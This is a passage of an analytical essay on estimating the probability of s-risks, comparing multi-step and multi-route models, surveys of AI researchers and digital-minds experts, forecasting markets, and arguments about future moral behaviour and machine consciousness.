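MacAskill uses a much smaller model that estimates the value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives by how good the future is likely to be if it does. If the chance of survival is 80% and the future is 10% as good as the best feasible one, the value is 0.08. Raising survival to 100% would add 0.02, while raising quality to 50% would add 0.32, so he thinks improving the future deserves more attention. The model does not include a separate probability of a net-negative future.

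Rethink Priorities, a research organization, uses simulations instead of single guesses in its cross-cause model, which compares the cost-effectiveness of very different charitable projects. The model draws 150,000 independent samples from the range for each uncertain input and calculates a result for each set of samples, which gives a distribution of outcomes. A negative outcome means that a project did more harm than good, which can happen whether or not the future as a whole is net-negative. Similarly, a project that prevents a rebellion or a plague can do good even in a terrible future.

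### Chains of steps and separate routes

People who argue about s-risks often use one of two simple models without giving numbers. Some say that s-risks are unlikely because many things would all have to go wrong, while others say that they are likely because any one of many failures could cause them.

In the argument from many steps, an s-risk occurs only if every one of several steps happens. With five steps, a probability of 50% for each gives 3% overall, 70% gives 17%, and 80% gives 33%. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on differences that people can hardly judge. Few could say why they chose 70% for each step instead of 80%, but that choice roughly halves the result.

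Carlsmith's warning about treating connected steps as independent applies here too. A civilization that runs vast numbers of digital workers without checking whether they can feel probably wouldn't stop using them if some suffered. If the five steps have probabilities of 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, their combined probability is 23%, compared with 3% if each is 50%.

Good outcomes can need many steps too. Dickens points out that the usual reasons for expecting wild-animal suffering to end depend on certain conditions. For example, a small number of altruists could end it only if they had enough resources to change the world and didn't face strong opposition from people who like nature as it is. Someone who doubts s-risks because they require many steps should doubt this outcome for the same reason.

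The argument from many routes depends on how closely the routes are connected. Ten routes with a 1% chance each give a 9.6% chance of at least one s-risk if they are independent, but only 1% if they all occur together or not at all. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls the routes independent, partly because some don't need digital minds, but the routes may share other requirements. Animal farming and authoritarian rule would probably have to spread to other planets to cause astronomical suffering, and a civilization that took suffering seriously might block most of the routes at once.

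A shared requirement matters less than one might expect, unless it is itself improbable. In each row of this table, ten routes share one requirement and are otherwise independent, and each route has a 1% chance overall:

| Chance that the requirement is met | Chance of each route if it is met | Chance of at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 2% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% |
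| 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

For someone who gives space colonization a 50% chance, treating the routes as independent causes very little error if the 1% for each route already reflects the chance that colonization never happens. If the 1% is the probability given that colonization happens, the total is half of 9.6%, or 4.8%.

The 1% is the weaker part of the argument. The chance of at least one route cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so ten routes with a one-in-a-million chance each give at most 1 in 100,000. Listing more routes strengthens the argument only if each one is reasonably likely. It can also mislead, because someone could divide "suffering digital workers" into miners, builders and researchers, give each a 1% chance, and triple the total without learning anything. The Center for Reducing Suffering is right that the combined chance is higher than the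 chance of any single route, but the combined chance can still be low.

A careful estimate needs both structures. In this invented example, large-scale colonization has a 50% chance, and three routes could follow from it:

- Digital workers: machines can feel (50%), colonists use such machines in vast numbers (40%), and the machines suffer enough to count as an s-risk (40%). The product is 8%.
- Wild animals: colonists spread them widely (10%), and they suffer enough to count (80%). The product is also 8%.
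- Conflict: 2%.

If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.92 × 0.92 × 0.98), or about 17%, and multiplying by the 50% chance of colonization gives 8.5%. Considering only the digital workers route would give 4%, and considering all three routes but leaving out colonization would give 17%.

### Ranges instead of single guesses

Two people can give the same probability for very different reasons. One might say 50% because a fair coin will decide the matter, and another because the answer is either almost certainly yes or almost certainly no and they can't tell which. Readers can't see this difference from the figure alone, but it affects how much each person could learn from further research.

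Alex Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* is about AI catastrophe, not suffering, but it shows how to combine ranges of probabilities across a chain of steps. Using steps based on Carlsmith's, Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely they thought each step toward an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity was. He then took one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

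With single numbers instead of ranges, Bates's survey implied a risk of 18.7%. About half of the simulated results were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more. His main estimate is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does. He concludes that people who worry about AI have been overestimating the risk.

Ranges do not by themselves support that conclusion. Suppose a chain has two steps, and each has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. There are four equally likely results:

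- low and low: 10% × 10% = 1%
- low and high: 10% × 90% = 9%
- high and low: 90% × 10% = 9%
- high and high: 90% × 90% = 81%

Three of the four are below 10%, which is the pattern Bates found. But the ordinary average is 25%, the same result as assigning 50% to each step and multiplying. A person who didn't know which of the four was true should bet on the event as though it had a 25% chance. Bates accepts that the ordinary average of his simulations is close to the usual estimates. His better point is that the average doesn't show whether we live in a fairly safe world or a very dangerous one, and that finding out would be valuable.

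He also warns that the method fails if the steps are connected. Suppose the same factors affect both steps in the example, so that both have a probability of 10% or both have a probability of 90%. The result is then either 1% or 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. The steps leading to an s-risk could easily be connected in this way, because future people who are callous about creating minds that suffer will probably also be callous about helping them afterwards.

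Unlike a chain of steps, where one low probability is enough to make the total low, a set of separate routes has a high total if any one route has a high probability. Suppose each of ten independent routes has a 90% chance of being nearly impossible (0.1%) and a 10% chance of being a serious danger (9.1%). Each route still averages 1%, and the average total is still 9.6%. In about 35% of cases, all ten routes are nearly impossible and the total is 1%. In the other 65%, at least one route is a serious danger and the total is about 10% or more. Applying Bates's method to these ten routes would therefore usually give a risk slightly above the average, rather than below it as with a chain of steps.

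## What surveys and forecasting platforms have asked

No published survey appears to have asked a defined group of people for the probability of an s-risk. Most surveys about the long-term future have asked about events like AI disempowering humanity, the chance of which Bates asked his 42 respondents to estimate. The closest substitutes are surveys about how much of its potential value the future will lose, and a few about machines that can feel.

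### Surveys of people who work on AI

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The first was how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research. The second was how likely this was to happen because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended.

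Another team had run a longer survey in August 2020, inviting 135 researchers at organizations working on AI safety and governance, including the Center on Long-Term Risk. The 75 who responded estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

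In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked them how likely the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence on humanity was to be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. According to a commenter on Manifold, a site where people bet on the answers to questions, the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from about 14% to 9%.

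| Survey | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | Drastic loss of value from too little safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Drastic loss of value from AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
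| AI Impacts, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run impact on humanity | 5% | 9% |

None of these events is added suffering (a), astronomical suffering (b), a net-negative future (c) or a near-worst one (d). But an answer to Bensinger's question about AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended does set an upper limit on the probability of (c) from that cause. If the future could have been good but such AI makes it worse than nothing, it has lost more than all of its potential value. Someone who answered 30% can therefore put the chance of a net-negative future from that cause anywhere between zero and 30%. The answer sets no upper limit on the probability of (b), because astronomical suffering could also occur in a very good future.

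One of Bensinger's respondents answered 20% to both questions but found the wording confusing, because it covered a great future that could have been drastically better as well as a future with "very negative utility". The respondent meant the 20% as a compromise between the two and would have given a lower number for the terrible futures alone.

The AI Impacts question is about harm to humanity. If people prospered while vast numbers of digital workers suffered, a researcher could still call the impact on humanity extremely good. The summit question has a similar gap, since humans could stay in charge and spread wild-animal suffering to other planets. The summit question also counts some futures that may be fine. One attendee saw a less than 10% chance of extinction and a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

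The team behind the 2020 survey also asked which kind of catastrophe was most likely, assuming that AI caused one. It offered five scenarios:

- a single hostile superintelligence that takes over the world;
- many AIs that seek influence and then fail catastrophically;
- AIs that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about;
- a war made worse by AI;
- deliberate misuse.

The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, while "other scenarios" got the highest median, 20%. Some respondents described what they had in mind by "other", and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. A future full of suffering could come under "other", but it could also follow from any of the five, so the answers don't show how much probability the researchers gave it. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing)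 to 6 (complete certainty).

### Why similar questions got different answers

The 2020 and 2021 surveys went to several of the same organizations. The median answer was 10% in 2020 and 30% in 2021, when the question was about AI that ignores its deployers' intentions. The 2020 question also covered war and misuse, so one would expect it to get the higher answers.

Part of the explanation is who replied. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where his colleagues' median answer was 70%. They made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. Without them and the people who named no employer, the median in Bensinger's survey was still 26%.

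The answer format may also have affected the results. Bensinger asked for a number, while the 2020 team offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger suspected that this list made low answers seem more normal. The effect could be larger in a survey on s-risks, because few people have a settled view of them. The same person might pick 0.01% from such a list but write 5% in a blank box.

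Small differences in interpretation can also greatly change a person's answer. One respondent who gave 50% to one of Bensinger's questions said they would give about 15% on a narrower reading. The 50% included futures in which humanity never builds advanced AI and so misses the best outcomes.

Readers of the results also disagreed about what counts as a "drastic" loss. Bensinger would include the loss of a tenth of all reachable galaxies, while the philosopher Toby Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for the loss of most of humanity's potential. A survey on s-risks would need a similar threshold for how much suffering counts, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's old and new definitions would set different thresholds.

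Estimates also depend on the time span. Aird mentions a survey of 395 people in the United States whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years.

People may also give lower numbers to avoid seeming strange. Bensinger thought that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. This pressure is presumably stronger for futures that resemble hell. Anonymity should reduce it, but earlier anonymous surveys got lower estimates than Bensinger's, so fear of seeming strange is probably not the main reason his figures were higher than most published ones.

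The Manifold commenter also suggested that the AI Impacts results reflect respondents using 5% as a placeholder for "small but non-negligible". If so, asking the same researchers about s-risks might produce another 5% that would mean very little.

Everyone in these surveys works on AI, and most of the smaller samples are made up of people who chose to work on its dangers. A critic of the summit survey estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that the organizers had recommended essays by some of the group's most central figures beforehand. One of the organizers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Even a representative sample of AI safety researchers would include people who have not thought about suffering.

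### Surveys about digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They reached no consensus on whether the welfare of digital minds will be net positive, neutral or negative, but leaned slightly towards positive.

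Respondents who expected positive welfare argued that people might design digital minds to be happy, or that the minds might be able to modify themselves. Those who expected negative welfare thought that designers might neglect welfare, that people might mistreat the minds, or that training might make them suffer. Most respondents thought only a small share of digital minds' welfare would occur before deployment, but some thought intense suffering in training could outweigh most other pleasant or unpleasant experience.

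This question bears on (c), but only for digital minds and under certain assumptions. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They also had to ignore any mind with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human, which leaves out simulated insects and the simplest of Tomasik's suffering subroutines. Caviola and Saad also excluded minds created by aliens, which matter to Tomasik and Soares.

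A slight lean towards positive welfare is weak evidence about astronomical suffering (b), because a mostly happy population could still include vast numbers of miserable minds, as in Althaus and Gloor's example. The early population could also be miserable overall but too small to be an s-risk. The median respondent expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and far more than a billion humans have ever lived.

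Other results from the survey could be used in an s-risk estimate. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will create one at some point. In the invented example from the previous section, the digital-worker route had a probability of 50% × 40% × 40%, or 8%, where the 50% was the chance that machines can feel. Replacing that 50% with 90% raises the route's probability to about 14%. The survey provides no figure for either of the two 40% guesses.

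Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably over-represented people who take digital minds seriously. The median probability that digital minds would exist by 2040 was 50.5% among researchers on digital minds, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. The forecasters may be better at prediction in general, or they may know less about the subject.

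The respondents sometimes misjudged what their peers thought. The AI specialists predicted, on average, that their group's median for 2040 would be 32%, but it was 50%. This is a problem for anyone who adjusts their own estimate towards what other experts seem to believe. Such impressions could be even less accurate for s-risks, because few people publish any figure.

The best-defined sample comes from the general public. *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat et al., 2025) uses 2,401 nationally representative responses collected in the United States in 2021 and 2023. Participants imagined a world in which sentient AI is widespread and made six forecasts, including whether people would exploit AI labour, treat AI cruelly or try to reduce its unhappiness. Their average answers were mixed. These forecasts are about how people would behave if AI could feel, so they don't provide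 a probability for any of (a) to (d). They also barely cover suffering that nobody notices or intends, which worries Tomasik most.

### Databases and informal polls

The 20 May 2020 version of Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates has no row for s-risks. Aird knew the difference between s-risks and existential risks well, having written the Venn-diagram essay on s-risks under the name MichaelA. The database's categories include AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and most rows concern extinction or existential catastrophe. Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers or talked to one another.

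A few rows concern the value of the future, which could include suffering. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failure to align AI, in a narrow sense, reduces the future's expected value by about 10%. Like MacAskill's average, this figure doesn't determine the chance of a net-negative future. The loss could come from a 10% chance of an empty future, or from a 1% chance of a future nine times as bad as a good one is good. Christiano said he had made up the number and would give a different one if asked again.

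*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) addresses the balance of good and bad more directly and lists arguments for and against the view that human expansion has positive expected value. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, concludes that its value is "not highly positive", based mainly on an average of several sets of numerical estimates and on adjustments towards other people's views. This is a useful check on the very optimistic ratios that some effective altruists give in private. But it is one person's synthesis, and an expected value close to zero is compatible with almost any probability of a net-negative future.

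Anthis also publishes a list of beliefs inspired by Tomasik's and Stafforini's, *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021). It gives a 67% probability that artificial consciousness will emerge as AI becomes more capable and 70% that AGI will not lead to the extinction of human society. The list, last updated in March 2026, has no entry for s-risks or for whether the future will be good overall. In a footnote to the 70%, Anthis links to a spreadsheet of probabilities on a similar question and calls the figure "no more than a gesture", because AI could also produce partial successes, such as a working society of digital minds organized around one person's goals. Human society would survive in such a future, but the minds in it might be miserable.

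Soares's essay invited readers to write down their own probabilities before reading his. Its question was better suited to s-risks than any in the formal surveys because his categories cover both net-negative (c) and near-worst (d) futures. But the respondents were self-selected, and because they were supposed to use their own values, an average of their answers would mix different forecasts with different moral views. Dickens's Facebook poll, which had 12 responses, had the further problem of combining extinction with dystopia.

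Votes about priorities are even easier to misread. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to concentrate on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which humanity survives. *Discussion Thread* (2025) shows participants' comments next to their positions on a scale of agreement, such as "29% agree". That figure measures how strongly someone agrees with a claim about priorities. One participant agreed mainly because she doubted that anyone could do much to improve those futures. She could hold that view whether she expected them to be wonderful or terrible. She also reported that the site showed her vote changing from 29% to 14% when she had not meant to change it.

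### Why a market cannot settle the question

Forecasting sites seem able to avoid small and unusual samples, because anyone can take part and accurate forecasters earn points or money. The long-range questions that people usually cite from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold are about deaths, economic damage or extinction. Aird records July 2019 Metaculus estimates of the chance that no humans will be alive in 2100, with a median of 1% and a mean of 8%.

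Forecasting platforms are poorly suited even to questions about extinction. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a commenter's joke that the best strategy is to enter the lowest possible probability, because nobody will care about their score if humanity dies out.

The arithmetic supports the joke. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 20% and enters a probability p. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is p² if humanity survives and (1 − p)² if it does not. The expected penalty is:

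0.8p² + 0.2(1 − p)².

The expected penalty is lowest when p is 20%, so the forecaster does best by answering honestly. But if the forecaster won't be around to receive the second penalty, only 0.8p² matters, and that is lowest when p is zero. A question about s-risks would have the same flaw if the bad future arrived long after the forecaster's death, or if whoever controlled it had no interest in paying out old bets.

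Long delays make market prices unreliable even for events that kill nobody. Imagine a ticket that pays a dollar in 74 years if some event has happened by then. At 5% annual interest, a buyer who thinks the event has a 30% chance should pay less than one cent for it today, because one cent in the bank would grow to about 37 cents, more than the ticket's expected payout of 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% should pay less than two cents. Traders have little reason to correct a price over a difference that small, and space colonization could take far longer than 74 years.

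Long-range forecasts can also contradict each other. On one reading of the Metaculus estimates, forecasters gave a 1% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 95% of humans by 2100 and a 2% chance of human extinction by then. A catastrophe that caused extinction would kill more than 95% of people, so the figures are hard to reconcile unless forecasters had another kind of extinction in mind. Different people may also have answered each question. If the questions closed next month, someone could profit from the mismatch and help to remove it.

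The biggest obstacle to forecasting questions about s-risks is deciding afterwards what happened. *probability of ai caused disaster* compares forecasts from the two sites and includes a question about whether AI will kill a million people or cause a trillion dollars of damage before 2070. A reader asked whether the DeepSeek episode already counted, since the company's AI model had wiped roughly a trillion dollars off technology stocks. The author thought the question writers meant damage caused more directly by AI. "More suffering than in all of history" would be much harder to judge than a sum of money, because someone would have to decide which machines can suffer and how much, and for (c) also how much happiness makes up for it. Anthis is 99% confident that there is no fact, independent of anyone's point of view, about which beings are conscious. If he is right, the answer would depend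 on how the question defined consciousness.

Some forecasters have suggested replacing a distant question with a chain of nearer ones that can be settled on time. People could predict what probability a group will give in five years, then what it will give five years after that, and so on. A Manifold market on whether the median for "extremely bad" outcomes will be above 5% in the next AI Impacts survey works similarly. A commenter there thought the market's 80% was too high and suggested about 55%. Such a market can reward people for predicting what AI researchers will say, but even the best forecast of their answers will repeat any mistakes they make about the future.

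## The two main disagreements: what future decision-makers will do and what machines will feel

Apart from differences in wording and values, much of the gap between the high and low estimates comes from disagreements about whether powerful agents will get rid of suffering they don't want and whether capable machines will be able to feel. Nobody can check either directly, but there is some evidence on both, and some estimates depend on the answers far more than others do.

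### Lazy people and cheap substitutes

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (West, 2017) briefly makes the optimistic case. West had started as a pessimist because of factory farming. The United States was killing about ten billion farmed land animals a year, roughly 31 per person, and technology seemed to be making their lives worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outside to get enough vitamin D. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep them indoors for life, and antibiotics let farmers pack them tightly together.

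In late 2014, a friend changed West's mind by arguing that people are lazy but mostly not evil, and that they cause suffering when it is the easiest way to get something they want. West thinks the easiest way mostly won't involve suffering in the future. Making meat doesn't obviously require an animal that feels, and harvesting cocoa doesn't require a worker who feels. Cars and trucks have already replaced the horses and mules that people used to beat. Some shoppers also pay extra for chocolate made without slavery, while West knows of no large group that pays extra for cruelty. As avoiding cruelty gets easier, he expects more people to do it.

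This argument explains factory farming instead of treating it as an exception, and it doesn't require people to become better. West says it is not a conclusive reply to worries about s-risks. Its weakest step is the claim that efficient solutions don't involve suffering. A reader of his essay imagined someone who wants to play a character in a realistic historical world. The easiest way to fill that world with people might be to simulate minds that can feel. Someone conceded in reply that this step becomes weaker the more uses consciousness has. Optimism about what people will do therefore depends partly on whether machines need consciousness to work well.

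### The historical record

The wider historical record gives the optimists some support. Anthis lists declines in violence, oppression, disease and poverty, especially since the Enlightenment, a case the psychologist Steven Pinker has made famous. He adds that the trend deserves particular weight if nobody knows exactly what caused it, because a forecaster without a good theory has little better evidence to use. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think that people have come to care about more kinds of beings over time and may come to care about farmed animals too. New tools also make it easier to help others. A person who finds an injured stranger can now call an ambulance instead of carrying the stranger home and nursing them.

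The gains in happiness are less clear. Anthis cites the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, in which reported happiness has barely changed since 1972 apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. A bigger problem for forecasts about digital workers or simulated animals is that most of the progress went to humans, who could protest, trade or fight. Societies also had selfish reasons for some reforms. Extending rights to more people, for example, gave employers more workers to hire.

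Farmed animals, which have no power, have fared much worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that meat consumption per person has grown for more than fifty years, even as people became richer and better informed. By their count, there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every human, and 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. The animals' suffering is a by-product of technology invented for other purposes, and knowing about it has not made most people stop eating meat.

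Anthis notes that this history can be read in two ways. People don't intend the suffering, which suggests that they would rather not cause it. But they could end it and choose not to, which makes it look intended. Both readings are compatible with people being willing to pay a little to spare a chicken, but not a lot. On that view, whether people spared digital workers would depend on how much it cost.

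In his list of beliefs, Anthis gives a 50% chance that animal farming will be less than a tenth of its current size by 2068. He is 74% confident that food technology will matter more than activism in ending it, assuming that neither AGI nor a population collapse comes first. If he is right, animal farming will end mainly because a cheaper product replaces it, as West's argument predicts. That process would do little to help any future victims for whom there was no cheap substitute.

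Cheap substitutes also don't prevent suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. The possible motives Anthis mentions include revenge, punishment, religion and sadism, and an agent might also threaten to torture simulated copies of a rival to get some of the rival's resources. He counts long prison sentences as a present-day example of using suffering as a threat. Threats may rarely need to be carried out, but in a large enough population even rare cruelty could have a vast number of victims.

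Anthis scored arguments like these for and against human expansion, then combined his own and other people's scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages are shares of *expected*-value estimates, so the 70% that were negative don't imply a 70% chance that the future will be net negative. Anthis recommends treating all such estimates with great skepticism.

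Past results can also be a poor guide to future safety. Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* (2020) grants that outcomes have improved, but argues that technology has added new catastrophic possibilities. A gambler who plays Russian roulette once a year for a growing prize, spinning the cylinder each time, has about a 40% chance of surviving five rounds, since (5/6)^5 is about 0.40. A survivor could point to five years of rising income, but would still have a one-in-six chance of dying in the sixth round. It is unclear how much of this applies to s-risks, since the essay is about catastrophe in general, but it weakens any argument that infers a good future directly from a good century.

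### Vinding's three cases

Vinding uses history to argue against being confident, though not against being hopeful, about the future. In 1900, Germany was a colonial power with widespread antisemitism, but it was very different from the country whose leaders approved the Final Solution in 1942. The historian Shulamit Volkov has asked why the disaster was so hard to see coming. Vinding suspects that the average German in 1900 would have given it a very low probability, and may have had no more reason to expect it than people today have to expect a moral collapse.

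His second case is Shantideva, a Buddhist monk (c. 685–763) who wrote a detailed and moving argument for compassion towards all sentient beings. If good arguments were enough, this one should have worked in the 1,300 years since. Vinding used to think that people only needed to hear such ideas, but his experience of animal advocacy has made him much more pessimistic.

The last case is that of Lewis Gompertz and J. Howard Moore, two early defenders of animals who wrote before factory farming existed. Gompertz wrote in 1824 that the evils of life would be put right in time, and Moore predicted in 1906 that his views would one day "represent Public Opinion and Law". Neither seems to have foreseen that the treatment of animals would get far worse or that the number of victims would grow so much. Vinding wonders whether activists today are making the same mistake.

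These cases are a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the chance of a moral disaster near zero. They are weaker evidence that decline is more likely than progress, because Vinding chose them to illustrate one side. A person in 1700 might have found the legal abolition of slavery as hard to imagine as a German in 1900 would have found the Holocaust. Germany also recovered, though only after other countries had defeated it. No outside power could defeat a government that controlled all of civilization. Anthis also lists the permanent fixing of values, perhaps by advanced AI, among the things that could stop further progress. Relying on history may therefore make us too optimistic, since most of it took place in a world of many rival states.

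Some people hope that a superintelligent AI would discover the moral truth and act on it. Tomasik doubts that there is such a truth, and doesn't see why a superintelligence would have to care about it if there were. Plenty of brilliant people know how much suffering meat production causes and eat meat anyway. Anthis agrees that people might not care about moral facts even if they found some. As a counterpoint, he mentions that human value systems share important features, such as treating suffering as bad. But people have agreed about that for a very long time, and their agreement didn't prevent any of the episodes in Vinding's essay.

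### Whether later generations could stop

The option-value argument is that a person who can't decide whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, because extinction is irreversible and survivors could still end civilization later.

Tomasik doubts that the survivors would choose well. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a 2019 master's thesis by Rozendal, also objects that descendants may not be wise or altruistic. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that agents who would stop for moral reasons are unlikely to have built a dystopia, and *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same point.

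The effect on a probability is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose careful people have a 50% chance of controlling the future, and 10% of their futures would be net-negative if they never changed course. Careless or cruel agents control the other half, and 40% of those futures are net-negative. The overall probability is:

(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 25%.

If the careful people always notice their mistakes and stop in time, the probability falls only to 20%. Reducing it much further would require the careless and cruel agents to stop as well.

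Stopping may also be physically difficult. Anthis points out that a civilization that had sent out self-copying spacecraft would have no easy "off switch". DiGiovanni notes that settlements many light years apart would find it hard to coordinate, so a civilization that spread before it had finished thinking might never be able to act on its conclusions.

Anthis calls the option-value argument circular because it assumes that humanity will use its options well, when the worry is that humanity will use them badly. The argument does seem circular as a reply to a convinced pessimist. But for someone undecided about humanity, the option has value in proportion to how much they trust the people who will hold it. Anthis allows that the argument has more force if aliens or evolutionary competition will cause most of the harm, rather than human choices. He also accepts that surviving civilizations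 can develop in more ways than extinct ones.

Gloor, whom *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes at length, makes larger concessions. He grants that some suffering may still be left to prevent after long reflection, and that descendants may learn things that change which dangers look worst. He thinks these points make preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, though not overwhelmingly so, for people unsure how much weight suffering deserves. Tomasik also finds it plausible that waiting and learning would be efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that the winners would gain enough to compensate the losers.

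A commenter on the same essay was less willing to trust even thoughtful humans. The commenter argued that keeping options open makes most sense when the options are one's own, and that humanity might choose the opposite of what one would choose oneself. A reflective civilization might accept an enormous risk of suffering to gain enormous happiness, or decide after long thought that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Part of this disagreement is about values, so evidence about future behaviour could not fully resolve it.

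### How much depends on future decision-makers

Stafforini's 10% for a net-negative future depends most directly on the idea that powerful agents will remove suffering they don't want, because he bases the estimate on what those agents will prefer. Soares's 1.4% for humans who keep control of their region of space and the "very low" guess from 80,000 Hours also depend on this idea. All three estimates should be higher if agents tolerate unwanted suffering whenever removing it is slightly inconvenient.

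Tomasik's 70% estimate would fall if the colonists were conscientious, but perhaps not by much, because even considerate colonists could add suffering simply because there would be so many of them.

The probability of astronomical suffering is also hard to lower. If a future had 10^35 beings, the population in Althaus and Gloor's example, and 1% of them would suffer without help, there would be 10^33 potential victims. If their rulers spared all but one in a million of those victims, 10^27 would still suffer, a hundred times as many as the 10^25 unhappy beings in the original example. Only an almost perfect effort would keep such a future from being an s-risk under the older definition, so evidence of ordinary human decency should lower the probability of astronomical suffering less than it lowers the probability of a net-negative future.

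Meat will probably provide the clearest test in the next few decades. If a substitute matches the real thing in price and taste and factory farming then shrinks quickly, West's view of laziness will look right. If rich countries still farm billions of animals decades after such a substitute arrives, the low figures will look too low. A harder test is whether people will help victims who cannot bargain when doing so requires sacrifice. For instance, countries might ban the worst farming practices before any cheap replacement exists, or begin to treat the suffering of wild animals as a serious problem. Anthis puts the chance that wild animal suffering will still not be a mainstream moral issue by 2100 at 55%, again assuming no AGI or population collapse. Neither test would reveal much about how an AI would behave if humans had lost control of it.

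### Whether capable minds are conscious

Tomasik finds it "moderately likely" that intelligent civilizations tend to be conscious. Consciousness seems to have developed in many kinds of animals on Earth, which suggests that it evolves easily. It also seems useful for planning, picturing things and keeping track of oneself. He adds that he may simply lack the imagination to conceive of intelligence without consciousness.

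Soares thinks that consciousness is more of an accident of human evolution. To suggest that thinking and feeling are less closely linked, he describes an imaginary time machine that performs a random series of actions, then rewinds the universe and tries again until it gets a universe full of paperclips. From the outside, this would look like the work of a brilliant planner, even though the machine does no thinking. Factories would go up and survive every attack, because the machine would have erased all the histories in which they fell.

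Soares acknowledges that nobody could build such a device, so the example shows only that something can pursue a goal effectively without being conscious. Tomasik's claim is about minds with limited time and energy, and consciousness might still be the most efficient way for them to plan.

Another of Soares's examples is a better reply to Tomasik. Suppose what mattered morally was whether people silently said "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as humans, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they say the words. Similarly, an animal or a machine might flinch from damage without having whatever makes pain matter in humans. Soares adds that people are far too quick to see minds in things, even in stick figures, so their sympathy is a poor way to detect consciousness.

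The comparison is less convincing for dogs, whose brains are built much like human ones, than for aliens or AI systems, which share no ancestors with humans. Soares also says that his probabilities depend on an incomplete model of consciousness that he hasn't explained, so readers can judge his reasons for distrusting intuition but not his reasons for the numbers.

He gives odds of 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced alien species are sentient rather than few, which is a probability of 33% or 25%. These odds assume that his model contains no huge mistakes, and he puts the chance that it does at about one in four. He has no estimate for that case. If few species were sentient whenever he was badly wrong, the lower odds would give:

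(0.75 × 25%) + (0.25 × 0%) = 19%.

If many were, the higher odds would give:

(0.75 × 33%) + (0.25 × 100%) = 50%.

His overall view could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 50%, and the top of that range is not far from "moderately likely".

Both men are talking about civilizations, but most by-product suffering would occur in the programs and robots a civilization uses. These may differ from whoever runs them, since conscious people can run unconscious software and an unconscious AI might simulate creatures that feel. Soares expects AI systems to have less in common with humans than evolved aliens do, so his figure for them would presumably be lower. But he also believes that machines can be people and hopes that humanity will create conscious minds in silicon. He and Tomasik mainly disagree about whether machines will feel if nobody tries to make them feel.

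Anthis gives a 67% probability that "artificial consciousness will emerge in the course of increasing AI capabilities". This is the only one of the three figures that is about machines, and it is close to the 73% median in Caviola and Saad's survey for someone creating a digital mind at some point. Anthis denies that there is a fact about which things are conscious and expects people to make the word more precise over time, so his 67% is a prediction about both what future AI systems will be like and what people will mean by "conscious". If people settled on a broad definition, his prediction could come true of machines that Tomasik would not regard as suffering. The 67% also does not cover how many such machines there will be or whether their lives will be good.

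### How much depends on machine consciousness

It matters a great deal whether machines cannot feel or just don't need to, because their makers could deliberately create happy digital minds only if feeling is possible.

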